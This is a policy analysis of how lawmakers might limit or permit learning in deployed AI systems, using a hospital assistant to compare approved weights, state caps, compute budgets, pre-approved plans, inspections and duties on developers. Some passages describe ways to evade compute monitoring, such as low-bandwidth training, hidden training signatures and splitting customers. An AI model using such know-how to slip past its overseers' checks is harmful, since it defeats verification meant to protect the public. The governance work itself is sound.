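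The reused logs pass every check in the table, but they could help train a much more capable model for everyone. The customer adapter fails recomputation, even though it might only adapt a model to one firm's house style. The checks therefore measure how much a particular machine learns, which can differ greatly from how much its work contributes to AI development.

### Will the distinction last?

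Ansari argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the distinction between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary". One reason is that models gain more from extra computation during use, and from fine-tuning and other adaptation after release. Another is that monitoring can tell training from inference only while their hardware activity differs, and that difference may shrink if their designs converge.

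Test-time training is a good example of this convergence. If developers adopted it in their main models, backward passes would become part of answering a question, and a verifier could no longer treat them as a warning sign. Existing classifiers have also been tested under easier conditions. Ansari cites one that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but in data centres where nobody was trying to deceive it. As of April 2026, Ansari had found no published study of how often power monitoring falsely reports training. Kimpson's experiment partly fills that gap and suggests that the electrical signatures still differ clearly, even when an operator tries to hide them. However, it compared training with ordinary inference, not with inference that includes small updates.

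Those who expect the distinction to remain useful rely mostly on differences in scale. In one of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's comparisons, training moved about 100,000 times as much data between machines as inference did. Reuter and colleagues go further and claim that large-scale training cannot fit within their limits even with a new algorithm designed for the purpose, because any method has to carry a great deal of learned information from one step to the next.

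The difference in traffic is already shrinking. Ansari cites research that distributed large-scale training with about 100 times less bandwidth between chips, which would leave a gap of about 1,000 times in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment. Even that gap may overstate the protection. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained as 20 copies that exchanged updates every 30 steps, compressed by a factor of 146. For a model with a trillion weights at four bytes each, an update compressed this much would be about 27 gigabytes and take 46 minutes to send at 10 MB per second. If 30 steps take five minutes to compute, that limit would make training about ten times slower, far less than the factor of 1,000 mentioned earlier for Plan A. Nobody has shown that the method works with a trillion weights and thousands of copies, so the real slowdown could be much greater.

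If the distinction failed, regulators would have to control what models do in use, and they are not ready for that either. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates 20 ways to govern inference and finds that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. None is adequate against a government with advanced capabilities that runs the models itself. These are mostly one researcher's ratings, and a second person checked seven, but they suggest that a treaty between rivals could not easily replace limits on training with limits on use.

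Ansari's warning and the argument from scale are largely about different kinds of training. The boundary is already unreliable for small updates and reused logs, mainly because a small lasting change can look like stored data and useful training data looks like any other answer. Large-scale pre-training is still easy to distinguish in ordinary conditions. How long that lasts probably depends more on progress in low-communication training than on continual learning. If test-time training became common, a verifier could stop looking for gradients and instead measure how much learned state passes from one session to the next, but only if the record of that state were complete.

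## How could a rule allow or limit learning in deployed systems?

A lawmaker who wants to stop the training of new models also has to decide what to do about small lasting changes, because banning all of them would end useful services. Take a hospital whose AI assistant drafts discharge letters and answers questions from staff. A supplier runs it on the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, in an inspected data centre. The assistant learns local practice in three ways:

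- It saves notes and retrieves the hospital's own protocols, so it knows, for example, that a pharmacist must check any letter that mentions a blood thinner.
- Every week, the supplier trains an adapter on about 5,000 letters that the hospital's clinicians have corrected. At 1,000 tokens per letter, this takes 4 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁶) = 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.
- Every week, the supplier also trains the shared model on corrections from 200 such hospitals, which takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

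Whether the hospital could keep each kind of learning depends on the design of the rule.

| Design | Notes and protocols | The hospital's adapter | Pooled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved weights only | Yes | No | No |
| One gigabyte per customer | Up to the cap | Yes | No |
| 10²¹ operations a year | Yes | Yes | Twice a year |
| Plan approved in advance | If the plan covers them | If the plan covers it | If the plan covers it |
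| Regular inspections | Until a failed inspection | Until a failed inspection | Until a failed inspection |
| Duties on developers or on inference | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Approved weights with text memory

> An operator may run only models whose weights are on the approved list, and may keep text between sessions if it records that text as part of the model's input.

This design is close to Plan A's. It permits notes, retrieval, saved skills and any cache that the operator can rebuild from text. The hospital keeps its pharmacist rule but loses the adapter, which held clinicians' unwritten habits, such as how much detail to give each local family doctor. The verifier needs the hashes of the approved weights and, for each session it samples, the model's full input.

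Critics can object that a model may become much more capable while its weights stay the same. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call improvements from tools, prompts and similar additions "systems gain" in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. Their main example is Big Sleep, which Google built by giving a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent based on a language model to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Such additions are often cheap, and once someone publishes the method, anyone can copy it.

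Supporters of the design can reply that text adds less than training when a task requires a new skill, as the comparison of the two 32-billion-weight models suggested. Inspectors can also read text, and a regulator can take a model off the list if people find a dangerous way to use it. This reply is reasonable if the aim is to prevent new models, but the hospital's assistant could still be unsafe, since notes alone can weaken refusals.

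### A cap on what each customer's system retains

> An operator may keep at most one gigabyte of learned state for each customer, in any form, and may not use it for other customers or merge it into a shared model.

The hospital could now keep its 414-megabyte adapter and would have room for nearly 300 million tokens of text. The verifier must measure the size of each customer's state, which it can do without reading the state, and sample sessions to confirm that no customer's state reaches another customer.

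A system that learns from only one hospital misses the experience of other hospitals, and this could matter to patients. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* describes a meeting that Britain's medicines regulator held in February 2026 with clinicians, companies and other specialists. They discussed a tool that helps identify inherited eye diseases, which any single hospital rarely sees. Another tool assesses skin lesions, and British datasets contain few images of darker skin. Both tools would improve slowly if they learned from one hospital alone. The supplier could still collect examples from many hospitals and submit a new shared model for approval, but the improvement would arrive later.

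The cap also affects who can afford a personal model. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that a set of weights runs efficiently only when it generates more than about 2,400 texts at once, and that one person with a private copy might face a cost penalty of 100 times or more. A private copy that writes 5,000 letters a week, one at a time and at a minute each, would be in use about half the time. The estimate applies to full copies of the weights. Customers with adapters can share the large model underneath, so a cap that rules out full copies restricts small customers less than it seems.

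A supplier might evade the rule by signing up a whole national health service as one customer. Lawmakers could prevent this by capping the number of people who share one state, for example at 10,000. They would also have to enforce the ban on merging, since repeated merges could eventually change the shared model as thoroughly as full training.

### A compute budget for updates

> An operator may use at most 10²¹ operations in any twelve-month period to change any one set of deployed weights. Inference run only to produce training data counts toward this limit.

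A budget permits every kind of learning in small amounts. The hospital's adapter would use 7.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a year, or 7% of the limit. The shared model would exceed the limit with its third weekly update. The supplier could instead train on a tenth of the corrections and update 23 times a year, but the hospital would learn less from the others, and the supplier might have no compute left for an urgent problem in November.

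The wording "any one set" matters because the operations for all 200 hospitals' adapters, if counted together, would come to about 1.5 × 10²² a year. That is nearly 15 times the budget, even though no hospital's adapter improves another's.

The verifier must see a record of every update and be able to repeat a sample of them. Accounting for chips would not be enough, because the facility with 10,000 H100s described earlier could perform 10²¹ operations in under two minutes.

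Compute is also a poor measure of what a system has learned. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an opinion column from October 2026, warns that small models that keep training could become far more capable than their size suggests while staying under every threshold. It cites the MIT experiments with self-written training data, in which a model with one billion weights went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70%, though this was only one narrow kind of task. A compute budget can't prevent such gains, but it can stop a deployed model from gradually becoming a new frontier model. At 10²¹ operations a year, an operator would need 1,000 years to reach the 10²⁴ at which MIRI's draft bans new training runs.

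### Updates approved in advance

> An operator may update a deployed system without new approval if the update follows a plan the regulator has approved and the new version passes the plan's tests against both the previous version and the first approved version.

American device law already works roughly this way. In Britain, such plans have no formal place in the regulations yet, and the MHRA used its workshop to explore how they might work. One of the test cases was NHS Safe Summarisation, a language-model tool that summarises patients' notes for clinicians and therefore resembles the hospital's assistant. The delegates' views, which are not MHRA policy, suggest where a plan's limits might lie:

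- Small changes to prompts could usually fall within a plan.
- Adding trusted local documents could improve the tool considerably, but would probably still need structured testing.
- Replacing the underlying model with another version would mostly fall outside.
- More training data from a group of patients already covered by testing might count as a minor change, while extending a tool from adults to children would probably require a new assessment.

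On these views, the hospital could retrain its adapter every week on adult discharge letters, but would need new approval before the children's ward used it. Unlike the first design, a plan would also cover the notes and protocols. The hospital would lose any improvements that nobody foresaw when the supplier wrote the plan.

The verifier must see the plan, the test results and the saved versions. MHRA reports strong agreement that plans should deal with cumulative change, because many minor updates can together alter a device's risks. Some delegates also worried that clinicians would check summaries less carefully as they grew used to the tool. This would be worse for a system that learns from corrections, because the supplier might treat a letter that nobody read properly as needing no changes. Delegates suggested watching for falling review times, although these can have innocent causes.

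For a general-purpose assistant, a plan would have to be either too narrow to be useful or so broad that it allowed almost anything. This is a strong objection, and the design probably works best for tools with a limited purpose. Even for those tools, the tests will become outdated. Delegates noted that a fixed set of test cases becomes less representative as a tool's use expands, but that replacing the set removes the standard everyone had agreed to measure the tool against.

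Britain may make it easier to update AI models used in healthcare. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its advice to the government on 10 September. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission found that the current framework makes timely updates to AI models difficult. It wants the MHRA to offer advance authorisation of changes and staged approval that begins in hospitals able to manage the risks. The government has not yet responded.

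### Regular inspections

> At least once every three months, an operator must let inspectors test its current system and any saved version they choose. If the current system fails, the operator must return to the last version that passed.

Inspections allow every kind of learning between visits, and no one has to define training. The hospital keeps everything the system has learned as long as the system passes each inspection. After a failure, the hospital could lose up to three months of learning overnight, and its staff would have to readjust to an assistant that was no longer adapted to their recent preferences. The verifier must see the current weights, the retained state and a complete set of saved versions, which is more than any of the previous designs require.

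*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that for systems that change continuously, quarterly checks may amount to "periodic snapshots of moving targets". Between quarterly inspections, the hospital's adapter would go through 13 versions, and a model updated every five hours, like Cursor's, would go through more than 430. A harmful change that appeared at a random time would last about 45 days on average before a quarterly inspection, and 15 before a monthly one. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a related mismatch in New York City, which regulates automated hiring tools as a class, but an audit can only measure the model that a provider's system returned on one date.

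Inspectors with access to saved versions can choose some at random and test what patients and staff encountered in February, as well as what the supplier presents in March. A hash can tie each result to one exact version. But testing old versions only reveals past harm, so the operator would still need its own tests before each release and a duty to call inspectors after a serious incident.

### Should lawmakers wait?

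In *8 Predictions* (August 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that many proposed rules assume a company trains a model, tests it and then releases it. If the model updates every day from millions of sessions, he writes, the moment between training and release "will not be a meaningfully distinct category in the future". He therefore thinks it would be a mistake to lock in a safety regime now. He argues that nobody knows what the technology will look like in even a year, and that the law might entrench an outdated approach that makes AI harder to control. If governments insist on evaluating companies, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections of their risks.

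Regular inspections can also catch models that a company uses internally before release. Anthropic used its Mythos model, Patel's own example, internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. A test tied to release could leave such a model unexamined for four months, but inspectors who visit every quarter would see it. Ord points to the same gap in the EU's rules, which would let a company make its best model much more capable without outsiders knowing, as long as it did not put that model on the market.

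People who want to halt the training of more powerful models can reply that Patel's criticism applies more to tests before release than to limits on training. MIRI's draft treaty would count a daily update as training whether it happens before or after release. A treaty of this kind would deliberately restrict the technology that Patel expects.

Waiting also makes a limit harder to set, because training keeps becoming more efficient. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, negotiators who waited two years would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ operations to about 1.1 × 10²³ for the same effect, so they would be asking more companies to make larger concessions.

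An inspection can find a dangerous model only after the model exists. By then somebody may have copied the weights, and restoring an earlier version on the company's computers would not recover the copies. Governments can repeal a bad law, but a treaty between rivals would be hard to renegotiate after it collapsed.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how soon someone might build a model too dangerous to exist, and on how hard it is to correct a bad rule. Patel is right that a single test before release suits learning systems badly, but that isn't a reason for lawmakers to wait, because inspections also need a law that gives inspectors access and lets them suspend a system. Lawmakers could pass that law now and have it expire after two years unless they renew it. An expiry date would address Patel's concern about locking in a mistake much better than it would address the concern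 behind a halt, because training could continue during the two years of inspections.

### Duties on developers, or on inference itself

> A company that spends more than a set amount on AI each year must report every quarter what its most capable systems, released or not, can do. It must test each of these systems with the most computation the system may use on a request.

The first half of this clause regulates the company and the second regulates inference. Neither half limits learning, so the hospital would lose nothing directly, though its supplier might pass on the cost. The verifier must see the company's test results, spending and inference settings.

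Ord says it would be very valuable to require companies to disclose their systems' current abilities and their plans for improving them. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, would place duties on companies and cloud providers in addition to setting rules for models. The British response to Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, shows how regulators can follow a product after launch. According to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), regulators told firms in November to assess later changes to their agents against the legal requirements, and Meta agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting on data protection.

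Several researchers want rules for inference, but most of their reasons have little to do with learning. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, points out that a model can perform much better if it uses more computation on each answer. DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the European threshold, matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The poster proposes that companies declare the largest reasoning budget per call, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and log the model's full reasoning in high-risk uses. These reforms address fixed models that use more computation per answer. The hospital's assistant could have the same reasoning budget in January and June, so the declaration would not show what it had learned in between.

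Only one of Ansari's three reasons for governing inference involves learning, which is that agents can draw much of their ability from tools and persistent memory outside the model. Ord's report for the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguishes inference that answers users from inference that helps to train a model. The first kind amounts to heavier use.

The second kind does involve learning. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program. A network played much better when it used a long search to choose its moves. The developers then trained it to predict those stronger moves without the search. After many repetitions, the network played at a professional level on its own. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen any laboratory succeed with this method for language models. If one did, much of the work could happen on computers that only run inference.

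| Reason for regulating inference | Who gives it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| More computation per answer makes a model more capable | Caparelli Piochi, Ansari, Ord, Goemans and colleagues | Heavier use |
| Tests used less computation than users can | Caparelli Piochi | Heavier use |
| Auditors can't see or trust the model's reasoning | Caparelli Piochi | Oversight of single answers |
| Capable models fit on consumer hardware | Ansari | Where models run |
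| Agents keep memory between sessions | Ansari | Learning in text |
| Inference produces training data | Ord | Learning in another model's weights |
| A model's weights may change after release | Goemans and colleagues | Learning in weights |

Rules for inference are still useful alongside the other designs, although a critic could conclude that they barely limit learning. They help because a learning system's controls can fail in different ways. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model, while controls outside it, such as limits on who may use it, can persist. In the hospital example, a separate program that stops the assistant from sending a letter without a clinician's approval would keep working even if an update changed the assistant's behaviour.

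Mint's column would put the main burden on the deployer, here the hospital. It compares AI developers to electricity companies, whose liability ends at the customer's meter, and argues that deployers should be strictly liable for harm from models that keep learning, whatever precautions they took. The comparison works poorly when the supplier runs the learning process, because an electricity company doesn't keep changing what is on the customer's side of the meter. The commission's approach, as HTN describes it, seems fairer. It would divide responsibilities between manufacturers, hospitals and regulators, and have contracts state which risks each side controls.

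### The commercial pressure to learn from use

Companies would probably make heavy use of any exception for learning in use. Patel expects leading companies to pull further ahead, because a better model attracts more users, whose work then improves the model. A company that tested a model internally for four months would lose four months of this learning to a competitor that released earlier. A rule that banned new training runs but allowed updates from use would give companies an even stronger reason to release early and do the rest of their training afterward.

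Patel predicts that companies may also press customers to share their sessions, by offering lower prices to those who do or withholding the best models from those who refuse. The hospital might have to choose between sharing its letters and using a weaker assistant. Customers would also find it harder to change suppliers, because they would lose what their assistant had learned about the job over months of use.

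A ban on pooling would remove much of the supplier's reason to demand the letters, since it couldn't use them to improve its main product. The ban would not make it easier for the hospital to switch suppliers, because an adapter works only with the model it was trained on. Text memory makes switching easier if the contract lets the hospital export its notes, because another supplier's model can read them on the first day.

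### What inspectors would learn about patients

Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring training runs. The problem is worse with a personal model, because inspecting it means inspecting what the system has learned about its users. The hospital's notes may name patients, and an adapter trained on discharge letters might reproduce parts of those letters when an inspector tests it.

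The six designs differ greatly in how much they expose. A cap on size exposes little more than a file's size and evidence that customers' states stay separate. With approved weights, the verifier has to rerun sampled sessions, whose inputs may include patients' records. Regular inspections expose the most, since inspectors need to query the whole system.

Current log retention practices already conflict with inspection. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that approved customers can arrange for it to keep no data at all. A quarterly inspector relying on these logs could examine only the last third of the period, and would have no logs to examine for a hospital that had arranged for no data to be kept. Keeping all logs for three months would solve this problem but expose much more data to theft.

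Inspectors can avoid some of the exposure by testing a copy of the assistant with invented patients, on an isolated computer that reports only whether the copy passed. This works well for checking behaviour, such as whether the assistant still refuses a dangerous request. It works less well when inspectors need to find out why the assistant failed, because the cause may be a note about a real patient. The hospital's own privacy officer could read that note and describe the fault, but the inspectors would then have to trust the hospital's description.
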